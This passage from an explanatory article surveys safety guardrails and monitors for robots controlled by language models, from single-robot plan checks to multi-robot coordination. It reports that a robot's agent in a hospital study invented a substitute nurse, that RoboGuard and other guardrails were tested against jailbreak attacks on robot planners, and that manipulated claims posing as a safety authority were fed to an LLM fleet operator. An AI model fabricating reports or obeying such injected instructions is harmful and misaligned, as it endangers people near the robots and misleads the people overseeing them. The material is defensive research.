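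G(!goto(east_corridor))

where the exclamation mark means "not". In words, no step of the plan may send the robot to the east corridor. The code can test this one step at a time, and a single bad step breaks the rule.

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | goto(lobby) | goto(east_corridor) | goto(store_room) | Breaks the rule at step 2 |
| B | goto(lobby) | goto(west_corridor) | goto(store_room) | Passes |
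| C | goto(lobby) | goto(store_room) | none | Passes |

Plan C shows a weakness in rules of this form, which cover the commands in a plan but not the path the robot takes between them. If the navigation software picks the shortest route to the store room and that route runs through the east corridor, the robot will enter the corridor despite the rule. To prevent this, the navigation software also needs to treat the corridor as closed.

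Rules about order are also easy to write. For example, `!goto(ward) U permission_given` keeps a robot out of a hospital ward until someone gives it permission to enter. Rules about motion are harder to write. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that this logic is poorly suited to problems where the robot's dynamics matter, such as how fast it can brake. One such rule is the speed limit near a person that SAFER enforces through its controller.

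RoboGuard returns a plan unchanged if it satisfies every rule. The last step, synthesis, is meant to follow the user's preferences as far as safety allows, but if a plan conflicts with the rules, the published algorithm drops the plan and keeps only the safety specification. For Plan A, that would rule out the corridor without specifying what the robot should do instead, so standing still would be acceptable.

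### How well did RoboGuard work?

RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed under jailbreak attacks from 92.3% to 2.3% in simulation, and from 100% to 0% on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot. These rates measure safety more directly than a task success rate, because a robot that refused every dangerous request would score perfectly. But they count unsafe plans rather than injuries, and only under deliberate attack, so they don't measure how often the guardrail would prevent an accident in ordinary use.

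The code applies each rule exactly as written, so the remaining failures probably came from rules that the language model got wrong or left out. The RoboGuard paper also says the system needs an accurate model of the world. Like RoCo's collision check, RoboGuard can't account for anything missing from its data, such as a blocked corridor that nobody has marked on the map.

Other guardrails check each action just before it runs. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into monitors. If a controller proposes a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the main ingredient of bleach, the monitor blocks it. *RoboSafe* (2025) also compares the proposed action with the robot's recent ones and, if it finds a violation, makes the robot replan. Checking recent actions matters for dangers that can't be detected from a single action, such as a hob the robot turned on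 earlier and never turned off.

### A judge that notices hazards

A guardrail can stop a robot from taking a dangerous action, but some hazards are present before the robot acts. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) placed six kinds of hazard in 30 simulated kitchens. They gave vision-language models a household task, such as heating a cup of water, and expected them to remove any hazard before continuing.

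The researchers tested recognition and action separately. One copy of a model assessed whether the scene contained a hazard, and a second copy chose the robot's next action. In a third test, the researchers added the first copy's answer to the second copy's prompt, making the first copy a "safety judge". The judge was an adviser, like the safety agent in SAFER, because it could not block anything.

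The table shows results for Qwen 3 VL 32b, an open model. For these results, the model received the camera image and an accurate text description of the visible objects and their states (metadata).

| Planted hazard | Recognised when asked | Removed without the judge | Removed with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance misuse: a metal or flammable object in the microwave | 75.7% | 0.7% | 71.1% |
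| Property damage: a phone, book or paper towels in the sink | 60.4% | 1.9% | 49.1% |
| Fire: a burner left on | 99.5% | 71.2% | 43.7% |
| Unsanitary: an object on a dirty floor | 82.4% | 24.3% | 8.1% |
| Fall or trip: an open cabinet | 16.0% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Spoilage: an open fridge | 9.5% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Average | 57.2% | 19.7% | 32.5% |

The judge helped most with appliance misuse. Without it, Qwen recognised three-quarters of these hazards when asked but removed almost none while working. Across the models tested, more than half of the wrong actions in these scenes were closing or starting the microwave to get on with the job. With the judge's warning in its prompt, Qwen removed nearly as many hazards as it could recognise.

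On average, the judge identified 57.2% of the hazards, but the acting copy removed only 32.5%. Adding the judge lowered the removal rate for two kinds of hazard. The share of lit burners turned off fell by 27.5 percentage points, even though the judge recognised nearly all of them, and the removal rate for objects on dirty floors fell by 16.2 points. Both falls are statistically significant under McNemar's test.

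Torres-Fonseca and colleagues don't explain these falls. Irrelevant warnings may have contributed, because the same model reported a hazard in 57.0% of scenes where the researchers had planted none. The scoring is also strict, counting a removal only if the model chose the one corrective action the benchmark accepts and labelled its purpose as removing a hazard.

The false alarms would matter more if the judge had a veto, because it would then halt the robot in more than half of the safe scenes. The judge only advises, so the copy controlling the robot has to tell real warnings from false ones. Both copies are the same model and have much the same blind spots.

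With a judge, eight of the nine open models tested removed more hazards on average, with gains of 3.6 to 18.1 points, while the ninth did slightly worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from 2025, was tested without a judge on a smaller sample of 100 examples. It removed 60.1% of hazards, although it had recognised 92.5% of them when asked.

The model's chosen actions did not change the simulated kitchen, so the benchmark measures whether the model chooses the right remedy, not whether a fire starts. At every step, the model saw a frame from a correct run and a correct list of past actions, so an early mistake could not lead to a worse one later. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues consider this a best case and expect a wider gap in real homes.

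### Judging one action against one picture

The judge in SafetyALFRED looks for anything wrong in the scene. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail with a narrower task, which is to assess whether a specific action would be risky in a given scene. The guardrail, EMBGuard, is a small vision-language model that receives one image and one proposed action in words. It reports whether the action is risky, what type of risk it creates and which hazard is responsible.

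Imagine a potted plant with a power strip below it. Watering the plant could cause an electrical accident, but moving the power strip away would make the scene safer. Choi and colleagues built a test of 329 real photographs around this distinction, using four kinds of scenario:

- the action triggers the hazard, as when the robot waters the plant (75 cases);
- the scene contains several hazards, and the guardrail has to find the one this action triggers (104 cases);
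- the hazard is there, but the action avoids it, as when the robot moves the power strip (75 cases);
- the hazard is gone, so the same action is safe (75 cases).

A guardrail that reacts to every visible power strip will fail the third kind.

The version of EMBGuard with 4 billion parameters classified 54.3% of the cases correctly, and the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 58.4% correctly. All the models did badly, though Choi and colleagues are right that EMBGuard is competitive with much larger ones. Because 179 of the 329 cases are risky, a program that called every action risky would score 54.4%. Gemini came close to doing that, flagging 83.3% of the harmless cases as risky. On a sample of 40 images, people scored 85.6% and the same version of EMBGuard scored 50.5%.

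EMBGuard did better on synthetic images like those it had trained on. It got 71.2% correct, while calling everything risky would have scored 63.8%. Its training evidently helped on these images, but little of that benefit carried over to real photographs.

False alarms were also common when the researchers checked whole plans in a household simulator. EMBGuard wrongly flagged 38.5% of safe steps, compared with 57.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29.0% for GPT-5.1. If the errors were independent, a plan of five safe steps would pass EMBGuard without a false alarm only about 9% of the time (0.615⁵). Each check took about 0.7 seconds.

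Choi and colleagues then passed the guardrails' warnings to the models that choose the robot's actions and measured how often the next action matched the remedy human annotators had chosen.

| What the warning got right | Next action matched the remedy |
|---|---|
| Both the type of risk and the hazard | 90.4% |
| Only the hazard | 78.5% |
| Only the type of risk | 58.6% |
| Neither | 28.4% |

This may help explain why a warning so often fails to remove a hazard. A general warning of danger doesn't show the robot what to fix. If the warning is for fire when the problem is a pan handle sticking out over the edge, the robot may turn off the heat and leave the handle where it is. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because hazards that are easy to identify may also be easy to fix. EMBGuard named the right hazard in only 23.4% of the steps it flagged.

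### How much simulated harm do guardrails prevent?

Different research groups developed RoboGuard and EMBGuard and tested them differently. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six guardrails, including these two, on the same simulated household robot. They gave the robot 300 unsafe instructions under several kinds of jailbreak and recorded whether the harm, such as a fire, occurred in the simulated home. This measures harm avoided more directly than counting unsafe plans does.

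With GPT-4o as the planner and no guardrail, 47.7% of episodes ended in harm on average. RoboGuard halved this to 23.9%, still far above the 2.3% reported in its own paper. The 23.9% and 2.3% figures count different things in different settings, so they don't conflict. One likely reason for the gap is that rules written for moving around a building may not cover household fires and electric shocks, which depend on what a robot does with objects.

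RoboGuard did not intervene at all in 82% of the unsafe episodes. Even if every intervention had prevented harm, the rate would have fallen only to about 30%. Something else must explain the rest of the drop, perhaps variation in GPT-4o's plans from run to run.

With EMBGuard, about 20% to 32% of episodes still ended in harm, depending on how the researchers connected it. It did better when it received only text, even though Choi and colleagues had trained it on images. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in another guardrail and suggest that simply adding an image can dilute the safety signal.

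The researchers also tested 300 safe instructions, because a guardrail that refused everything would prevent all of this harm but be useless. None of the guardrails was best at all three of preventing harm, allowing ordinary work and running quickly. Timing also mattered, because a check on the instruction can stop a robot before it plans anything, but a check on each action may come after the robot has carried out part of the plan.

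### One robot's plan, one robot's view

The position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* distinguishes three kinds of safety: action safety (physical limits and constraints), decision safety (whether an action is appropriate in its context) and human-centred safety (how well the robot conforms to people's intentions and norms). RoboGuard, the SafetyALFRED judge and EMBGuard mostly check decision safety. They leave the physical details of movement to other software, and their inputs describe a single robot's situation.

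| Check | What it receives | How it treats other moving things |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | One robot's functions, rules, semantic map and proposed plan | As entries in the map, which it assumes is accurate |
| SafetyALFRED's judge | One robot's goal, past actions and camera view, sometimes with a text description of the scene | As part of a still scene |
| EMBGuard | One image and one proposed action | As part of the image, if they are in view |

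Choi and colleagues left collisions out of EMBGuard's seven risk categories because they consider collision avoidance a job for the robot's own motion planning. They also assume that the image shows every relevant hazard, so EMBGuard misses a lit stove outside the frame or a second robot approaching from behind.

RoboGuard could in principle have a rule about another robot if that robot appears in the map. The rule might forbid going to the room where that robot is now. But the map shows the present and not the other robot's plan, so the rule can't account for where that robot will be when the first one arrives. None of the three checks receives two robots' plans together, and testing a joint constraint on where both robots will be requires at least that.

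## How can a team be unsafe when every robot passes its own check?

Two delivery robots, each weighing 180 kg with its load, arrive at a lift with a 300 kg limit. Each robot's guardrail compares that robot's weight with the limit and lets it enter, but together they weigh 360 kg. Both guardrails work as designed, but each checks only one robot, and the limit applies to the total weight in the lift. RoboGuard would have the same problem, because it checks one robot's plan at a time.

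### Local and joint safety

Let Sᵢ be the set of states and actions that robot i's guardrail accepts, and let J be the set of combinations that are safe for the whole team. If the robots have only their own guardrails, any accepted state of one robot can occur alongside any accepted state of another. The danger lies in

(S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ) \ J

which contains every combination that passes all n local checks but is outside J.

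For the lift, we can draw this set on a graph with one robot's weight on each axis. The two guardrails accept every point in a square from 0 to 300 kg in both directions. The safe combinations form a triangle, because the two weights must add up to 300 kg or less. Half of the square is outside the triangle, including the point (180, 180).

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) calls a condition on one robot unary and a condition on two robots binary. A speed limit is unary, and a minimum distance between two drones is binary. Some joint constraints involve more than two robots. Three 120 kg robots would pass a check of every pair against the lift's weight limit, since each pair weighs 240 kg, but together they weigh 360 kg and exceed the limit.

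### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose two robots drive towards each other, each at 1.5 m/s, and each can brake at 1 m/s². A robot moving at speed v with braking a needs v²/(2a) to stop, so each needs 1.5²/2 = 1.125 m. If either robot brakes when a wall is 1.5 m away, it stops 0.375 m short of the wall.

When the obstacle is the other robot, both start braking with 1.5 m between them, but they need 2.25 m in total to stop. They collide after about 0.63 seconds of braking, each still moving at about 0.87 m/s. Both guardrails followed the rule, but the rule works only for stationary obstacles.

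Braking at 2.25 m would prevent the collision only if both robots do it. If one brakes and the other keeps going, they still collide in less than a second. A longer braking distance wouldn't help, because the moving robot would eventually reach the stopped one.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | In the corridor | At the lift | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case local margins | Both robots brake at 2.25 m | A 150 kg share each bans both robots | Refuses many safe combinations |
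| Reservations | One robot holds the corridor while the other waits outside | One robot rides, then the other | Robots can block one another for good |
| Joint planner | One robot takes another route | The plan includes two trips | The plan fails if a robot is late |
| Central monitor | It makes both robots brake at 2.25 m | It refuses the second robot | It needs current data from every robot |

Worst-case margins need no communication. They shrink each Sᵢ until every remaining combination is inside J, and how much this restricts the robots depends on the shape of J. In the corridor the restriction is small, since a robot that can't tell another robot from a wall brakes only 1.125 m earlier than necessary at every wall. At the lift, the largest equal shares that fit inside the triangle are 150 kg each, so neither robot could ever use the lift, even alone. With shares of 180 kg and 120 kg,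 one robot could use the lift but the other never could.

Reservations avoid this because a robot's permission depends on what the others are doing. While one robot has the lift reserved, the other may not enter. When the first leaves, the full 300 kg is available again.

A joint planner evaluates the robots' actions together, as RoCo's collision check does for the arms' poses. The planner can find solutions that no local rule would, such as sending the lighter robot ahead with part of the load. But the plan is safe only while the robots follow it.

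A central monitor tests J directly as the robots move. The number of pairs it has to compare, n(n − 1)/2, rises from 45 for ten robots to 499,500 for 1,000. Every robot also has to send its state and receive a reply in time. If that takes 0.2 seconds in the corridor, the robots get 0.6 m closer, so the monitor has to act when they are 2.85 m apart instead of 2.25 m.

### When reservations cause deadlock

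Two robots can deadlock while both are obeying the rules. Suppose one is in the lift and can't leave until the corridor outside is free, while the other is in the corridor waiting for the lift. Each occupies the space the other needs, so neither can move.

*Distributed Collision-free Protocol for AGVs in Industrial Environments* (2011) gives an example in which four automated guided vehicles (AGVs) stand on the four sides of a crossing, and each is headed straight across to the spot where the opposite vehicle stands. Letting one vehicle go first doesn't help, because its destination is still occupied. The protocol resolves this by priority. The two lowest-ranked vehicles plan a way round, the third waits, and the fourth crosses.

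Deadlock can also build up from moves that are each harmless on their own. *OpenRing* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a warehouse with one-way aisles in which each stretch between crossings holds two vehicles. A local check lets a vehicle enter a stretch whenever there is room. Eight vehicles can fill the four stretches around a block with every entry, including the last, passing this check. If the front vehicle in each stretch then needs to enter the next one, none of them can ever move.

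OpenRing adds a guard that checks further ahead. Before a vehicle takes the last free place in a stretch, the guard checks which stretch the front vehicle there is due to enter next. If that stretch is also full, the guard does the same check for its front vehicle, and so on. It allows the move if this chain reaches free space or an exit, and refuses it if the chain returns to where it started. Route changes must pass the same test.

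In simulation, three conventional planners deadlocked in 80 of 126 runs when vehicles had to follow the planned order at each crossing. With the guard, none of the 126 runs deadlocked. The 80 deadlocks occurred under a strict ordering rule, so they don't show how often ordinary warehouses deadlock. Such a rule can stop vehicles even when they have room to move, if each is waiting for another to go first. OpenRing therefore treats the order as advice that expires after a set time.

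The guarantee holds whatever the planner proposes, so it should also hold when the planner is a language model, although Lin and colleagues did not test one. The guarantee also limits traffic. If vehicles may stop at any time but must never stop inside a crossing, a stretch with B places and a travel time of T seconds can carry at most B/T vehicles per second. With two places and a 10-second trip, the limit is 12 vehicles a minute.

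### Order, timing and stale information

Whether a combination of actions is safe can depend on their timing. One robot may be allowed to start a conveyor belt, and another to reach onto the belt while it is stopped, but the second robot must withdraw its arm before the first starts the belt. To express this requirement, J has to cover sequences of actions as well as single moments.

Timing causes similar problems with shared equipment. Two jobs at the same workstation conflict if the second starts before the first finishes. For example, one robot might have the station from 10:00 to 10:10 and another from 10:12 to 10:20. If the first job runs five minutes late, the two will conflict, even though neither robot has changed its plan.

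A check that uses the right rule can still fail if its data is old. A monitor using positions from half a second ago would calculate a 3 m gap in the corridor when only 1.5 m was left, and the robots could no longer stop in time. At the lift, both robots might read "empty" at the same moment and both drive in. To prevent this, the system has to check the lift and reserve it in one indivisible step, known as an atomic commit. OpenRing similarly counts a vehicle as being in its next stretch as soon as the guard approves the move, before the vehicle arrives.

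### Control barrier functions for pairs of robots

The 2.25 m margin is right for only one pair of speeds. Two robots moving toward each other, each at 0.5 m/s, need a margin of just 0.25 m. Control barrier functions, which SAFER uses to keep a robot away from a person, can adjust the margin continuously.

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, define one such function for each pair of robots:

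h = √(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)(d − d_min)) − c

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two robots' maximum braking rates, d is the distance between them, d_min is the smallest distance allowed and c is the speed at which they are closing. The square root is the fastest closing speed from which they could still stop in time. The pair is safe while h is zero or positive.

The controller limits how fast h may fall, as SAFER's does, but uses the cube of h:

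ḣ ≥ −γh³

Here ḣ is again the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive constant.

The table applies this to the corridor, with γ set to 1 and d_min to zero. In every row, the robots are closing at 3 m/s.

| Gap | Fastest closing speed they could stop from | h | Combined braking required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 m | 4.6 m/s | 1.6 | None |
| 4 m | 4.0 m/s | 1.0 | 0.5 m/s² |
| 3 m | 3.5 m/s | 0.5 | 1.6 m/s² |
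| 2.25 m | 3.0 m/s | 0 | 2.0 m/s², the most they have |
| 1.5 m | 2.4 m/s | −0.6 | 2.6 m/s², more than they have |

The last row is where the original local rule would have started to brake.

The controller again changes the robots' commands as little as the condition allows. If both robots in the 4 m row were commanded to keep their speed, the controller would make each brake gently at 0.25 m/s².

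This version needs a central computer because the condition covers the sum of two robots' actions. Mehmood and colleagues point out that two separate controllers can't independently satisfy a condition on both robots' actions unless they first agree who will do what. The usual solution is to split the condition into two local ones, each covering half the requirement. If both robots meet their local conditions, the pair is safe.

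This works like the 150 kg shares at the lift, and it also rules out some safe combinations. But here the controllers recalculate the shares from the robots' current positions and speeds, so robots that are far apart can move almost freely. The shares can also be unequal. Wang and colleagues base them on how hard each robot can accelerate or brake, so the more agile robot does more to avoid a collision.

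Local shares also reduce the number of pairs to check. With the corridor robots' limits and the same γ, the paper's formula gives a radius of about 5.3 m, and a robot can ignore any others farther away than that. A robot with four neighbours inside that radius checks four conditions, whether the team has ten members or 1,000.

### Tests on real robots, and two ways to get stuck

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the method with three small Khepera robots and a larger, slower Magellan Pro. The robots had to swap places across a rectangle, with a controller that did not account for collisions. A motion-capture system supplied their positions. When the robots came close to each other, the small ones turned aside while the large one kept going, and all four reached their goals.

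*The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory that uses the same approach and lets outside researchers run their own code on real robots. The safety layer runs more than 30 times a second and changes users' commands as little as possible. In one test, ten robots swapped positions with the safety layer running. This resembles a team run by language models because the program choosing the actions can't be relied on to be safe. But no language model controlled the robots in either demonstration.

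Both demonstrations concern harm avoided more than task success, and the method can keep the robots safe but hinder the task. If two robots' goals conflict, both may stop indefinitely. In *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019) show that these deadlocks occur at the boundary of the safe set, where the push towards each robot's goal exactly balances the push away from its neighbours. They tested a method for resolving deadlocks on real Khepera robots. The difficulty of the analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots.

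The second, more dangerous problem is that in a crowd, the conditions for different pairs may conflict, so that no command satisfies all of them. One neighbour's condition might require a robot to move left while another's requires it to move right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a safety-critical system would need conditions that are always possible to meet.

A newer design prevents deadlock among robots whose corridors cross. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) allow at most one robot at a time in the conflict zone, whose size depends on the robots' stopping distances. One function covers every pair of robots, and a table of preferences makes some robots more likely to give way without fixing the order in advance. The paper derives conditions under which the robots can't all end up stopped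 and waiting. It tests the design only in simulation, and the central controller needs every robot's state.

These calculations also depend on accurate measurements. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (Luo, Sun and Kapoor, 2019) extends the method to uncertain positions and movements, and requires commands to be safe with a chosen probability. The distribution of the measurement errors can be unknown, but the errors must have a maximum size.

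### Runtime assurance

A barrier function is one way to implement runtime assurance, in which a primary controller pursues the task and a separate mechanism changes its commands only when they would be unsafe. The primary controller can be a neural network, a language model or a person, because the safety argument depends only on that separate mechanism.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the primary controller was a student F-16 pilot. The student lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This is direct evidence of harm avoided outside a laboratory, but the system was preventing a crash into the ground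 rather than a collision between aircraft.

The tutorial also distinguishes states that break no rule now from states where the robots can keep from breaking one. Two aircraft 31 m apart satisfy a 30 m separation rule, but if they are closing too fast to turn away in time, they are already unsafe. Similarly, the corridor robots at 2 m haven't touched but can no longer avoid colliding. A check for current collisions would miss both cases.

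Simplex, a well-known form of runtime assurance, combines an advanced controller for the task, a simple controller with a safety proof, and a switch between them. Mehmood and colleagues give every robot its own copy. A robot switches to the simple controller if, in the worst case, it or any neighbouring pair could reach a state they can't recover from in the next time step. It switches back only when there is enough margin for several steps.

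In a simulation, 15 flocking agents had to stay at least two units apart from each other. Without the safety layer, agents broke this rule repeatedly until the flock settled after about 40 seconds. With it, they never broke the rule and the flock settled in about 18 seconds. The simple controller was active only 2.47% of the time on average. The comparison used one pair of runs from the same starting positions, so most of the support for safety comes from the proof.

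The proof assumes that every agent runs the system, starts in a recoverable state and senses its neighbours accurately. The first assumption formalises the requirement that both corridor robots brake. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) specifies such dependencies as contracts, in which each component guarantees certain behaviour as long as the others meet their guarantees. If a robot from another supplier joins the team without the contract, the proof no longer covers the robots around it.

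### Checking a mission before committing to it

Barrier functions handle motion, but a mission also has team-wide constraints on tools, energy and the order of tasks. LLM agents are more likely to propose changes to these than to choose braking rates.

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*, published in June, separate proposing a change from committing to it. A language model, an optimiser or a simple rule may propose that a robot take a task, wait or repair a broken plan. None of them can change the official record of the mission. Fixed code first checks six things:

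1. the earlier tasks that this one depends on are complete;
2. the assigned robots have the required abilities;
3. they will have enough energy left;
4. the timing fits existing commitments;
5. no other robot has locked the same resource;
6. the change doesn't alter protected work or override a safety hold.

If the proposal passes, the system updates the task list and the resource locks in one atomic commit. If two robots ask for the lift at the same time, the system commits one proposal and locks the lift, then checks the other proposal against the new record and rejects it. But a lock is stricter than the weight limit. Two 100 kg robots could safely share the lift, but they would have to take turns unless someone added a rule about total weight.

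The main test used a simulated factory with 12 robots and 72 tasks. The table gives the average number of violations per run over five runs.

| Version | Invalid commitments | Lock violations | Duplicate assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple shared log instead of the governed record | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Full system, but replanning everything after a fault | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
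| DART-DAG, an earlier allocation method | 200.4 | 222.0 | 0 |
| LiP-LP, an earlier allocation method | 132.6 | 157.4 | 0 |

All five versions completed every task, so a benchmark that measured only task success would have scored them equally. A lock violation means that the record assigned one resource to two robots. This might lead to a collision or only to a delay, so the number of violations doesn't show how many accidents would occur.

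The clearest test of the checks used a simulated construction site with 12 robots and about 200 tasks. Over 30 runs, removing the verifier raised the average number of invalid commitments from zero to 26.7. The completion score, which includes a penalty for violations, fell only from 0.921 to 0.902. The zero is largely by design, because the system rejects any proposal that fails its checks. It shows that the software enforces the rules, but not that the rules cover every danger.

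Checking also took most of the computing time. On a larger site with 20 robots, it took about 150 of the 154 seconds the system spent on decisions in an average run.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the record to be accurate or err on the side of caution, so an old battery reading or a false message from a robot could defeat it. The system doesn't prevent physical collisions, and the simulator leaves out sensor errors, faulty motors and poor wireless links. The tests used no physical robots, and the paper doesn't name a language model that supplied the proposals. The paper is therefore evidence about how to govern a simulated robot team, but not about how often an LLM's proposals would be unsafe.

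### QuadSentinel's team of guards

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuadSentinel*, published in December, apply a similar idea to software agents. The guard reads the messages between agents as well as their actions. Before the agents start work, a language model turns written policies into logical rules, which a person can review. Four components then share the work:

- the state tracker records which relevant facts are true;
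- the threat watcher gives each agent a risk score based on its behaviour;
- the policy verifier tests the recorded facts against the rules;
- the referee decides whether to allow or block the message or action.

One rule forbids "this information is sensitive" and "this action publishes it" from both being true. The facts stay in a shared record, so one could come from an agent that reads a password and the other from an agent that posts a file. A guard that monitored only the second agent might not detect that the file contained a password.

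QuadSentinel relies more on language models than the mission-state system does. A model judges which facts are true, and the referee, also a model, decides whether a violation is serious enough to block. The mission-state system blocks any proposal that breaks a rule.

Yang and colleagues tested QuadSentinel with a team of software agents called Magentic-One on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts. QuadSentinel classified 91.5% of 176 cases correctly. The published rates correspond to catching 75 of 88 unsafe cases and wrongly blocking two of 88 safe ones. The researchers also counted a block when the underlying model refused a task by itself, so QuadSentinel may not have been responsible for all 75.

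In QuadSentinel, when the first referee wants to block something, a stronger model reviews the decision. Without this review, the system caught all 88 unsafe cases but also blocked 30 safe ones. With it, the system blocked 2 safe cases and missed 13 unsafe ones. Accepting more missed cases for fewer false alarms may be a good trade for an office assistant, but it could be a bad one for a robot near people.

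On ST-WebAgentBench, a set of business tasks on websites, QuadSentinel was 93.6% accurate and an earlier guard, ShieldAgent, was 91.1% accurate when protecting the same kind of agent. The paper also reports better results than ShieldAgent on AgentHarm, but there the two guards protected different systems, so the guard may not explain the difference.

Neither benchmark involves robots. AgentHarm's unsafe cases come from harmful requests, so they don't specifically test whether QuadSentinel can detect actions that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Testing that would require cases like the lift, in which every agent's action passes its own check.

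The guard nearly doubled token use and added 33% to the running time on AgentHarm, or about 20 seconds per task. That delay might be acceptable while a mission is being reviewed, but not while two robots are approaching each other in a corridor.

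## What happens when a robot passes false information to its team?

Any check on a whole team depends on what the robots report. Suppose a warehouse robot's camera mistakes a shadow for a fallen pallet, and the robot reports that aisle 4 is blocked. The supervisor adds the blockage to the shared map, and the other robots use aisle 5 instead. Since none of them enters aisle 4, none finds out that it is clear. An agent that reads the team's log an hour later will find one report of a blockage, a dozen detours and no trips through the aisle. It could mistake the detours for confirmation of the blockage, although the robots took them only because of the first report.

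### Why repetition is not confirmation

Suppose aisle 4 is really blocked 2% of the time. The camera detects 90% of real blockages, but also reports one in 5% of clear aisles. By Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds of a blockage by

0.90 / 0.05 = 18

One report therefore raises the probability from 2% to 27%. A second robot that looks for itself and agrees raises it to 87%, but one that only repeats the first report, or takes a detour because of it, leaves it at 27%. A supervisor that counts the detour as a second sighting will put the probability at 87%, although the claim is still probably false.

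Teams of language models are prone to this mistake. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how software agents can turn one unsupported claim into a false consensus by repeating and endorsing it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled the process in teams of software agents. In their model, the chance that an agent newly adopts a false claim in the next round is

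1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

where k is the number of its neighbours that already hold the claim and β is the chance that any one of them passes it on. For a team in which every agent talks to every other, the best fit was β = 0.37. One neighbour then gives a 37% chance of adoption, and three give 75%. The agents behaved as if each copy of the claim were new evidence.

### Honest mistakes

An error can spread even if every later agent does its own job properly. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined factory, in which a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". Without checking the figure, the purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the production agent books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks.

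In another of their examples, the original message is true. After a power cut, an agent managing the electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. Robots could have the same problem with a word like "clear". One robot might use it to mean that the pallet has gone, while another takes it to mean that the floor is also dry.

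Some false reports are not based on any observation. In the hospital study, for example, a robot's agent invented a substitute nurse, and the manager accepted the claim.

The harm a false report can do also depends on the kind of error. A false report that an area is safe can send a robot into a person or a hole, while a false report of an obstacle mostly wastes time because the robots become too cautious.

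### Why a false obstacle affects robots nowhere near it

*Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (Bin Khalid and Min, 2026) studies false reports of obstacles in a simulated warehouse. The robots share a reservation table, which records the cell each robot will occupy at each moment. A planner routes the robots one at a time, and each new route must avoid existing reservations.

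Suppose robot A moves from aisle 4 to aisle 5 and reserves a crossing at step 20. Robot B never needed aisle 4, but it would have used that crossing then. It now has to wait or take another route, and its new reservations may obstruct robot C. Bin Khalid and Min call this spread of changed behaviour a behavioural cascade.

In these experiments, the false claim comes from outside the robot team, in a message to the LLM operator that assigns the fleet's work. The message appears to come from a safety authority. Each test begins after the operator has accepted the claim, so the results cover only what happens next. The reservation table would spread the detours the same way if the claim came from a robot with a faulty camera.

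### Verify, adapt or hold

The simplest way to resolve a doubtful report is to send a robot to look. In the aisle 4 example, a second robot that looked and saw a clear aisle would lower the probability of a blockage from 27% to about 4%. But a team that stops work to investigate every claim may lose more time than the claim would have cost. Bin Khalid and Min's system therefore uses a second LLM, the verification module, to give each robot one of three roles:

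- Verify: go to a spot with a view of the claimed obstacle and look.
- Adapt: take a detour around it for now.
- Hold: keep to the existing plan.

The roles depend first on whether the claimed obstacle lies on any robot's remaining route. If it doesn't, the inspection can wait. If it does, the module needs an inspector that can reach a spot within two cells of the obstacle with a clear line of sight to it. The module then compares the inspector's travel time with the time before any other robot would reach the obstacle. If the inspector needs seven steps, a robot that would reach the obstacle in 12 can hold, but one that would reach it in five has to adapt.

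The claim never enters the trusted map. Whenever any robot sees that a claimed cell is empty, fixed code reopens the cell and the planner shortens the detours. The verification module never receives the original message, so the message's appeal to authority can't influence it directly. But the module runs on the same model as the operator and may share some of its weaknesses.

### With and without containment

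Bin Khalid and Min tested fleets of three, six, nine and 12 robots on a grid of 48 by 28 cells, with 15 successful runs for each fleet size and kind of claim. In each run, they started every method from the same situation with the same false claim. They measured success mainly by how much unnecessary travel a method prevented:

containment = 1 − (extra travel with the method / extra travel if the team simply accepts the claim)

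Extra travel is how much farther each robot travels than it would have without the claim. If accepting the claim adds 20 cells to the fleet's journeys and a method adds four, the score is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. A negative score means the method caused more extra travel than accepting the claim.

| False obstacles | 3 robots | 6 robots | 9 robots | 12 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cells on some robots' routes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
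| A barrier of two to five cells on every robot's route | −0.65 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
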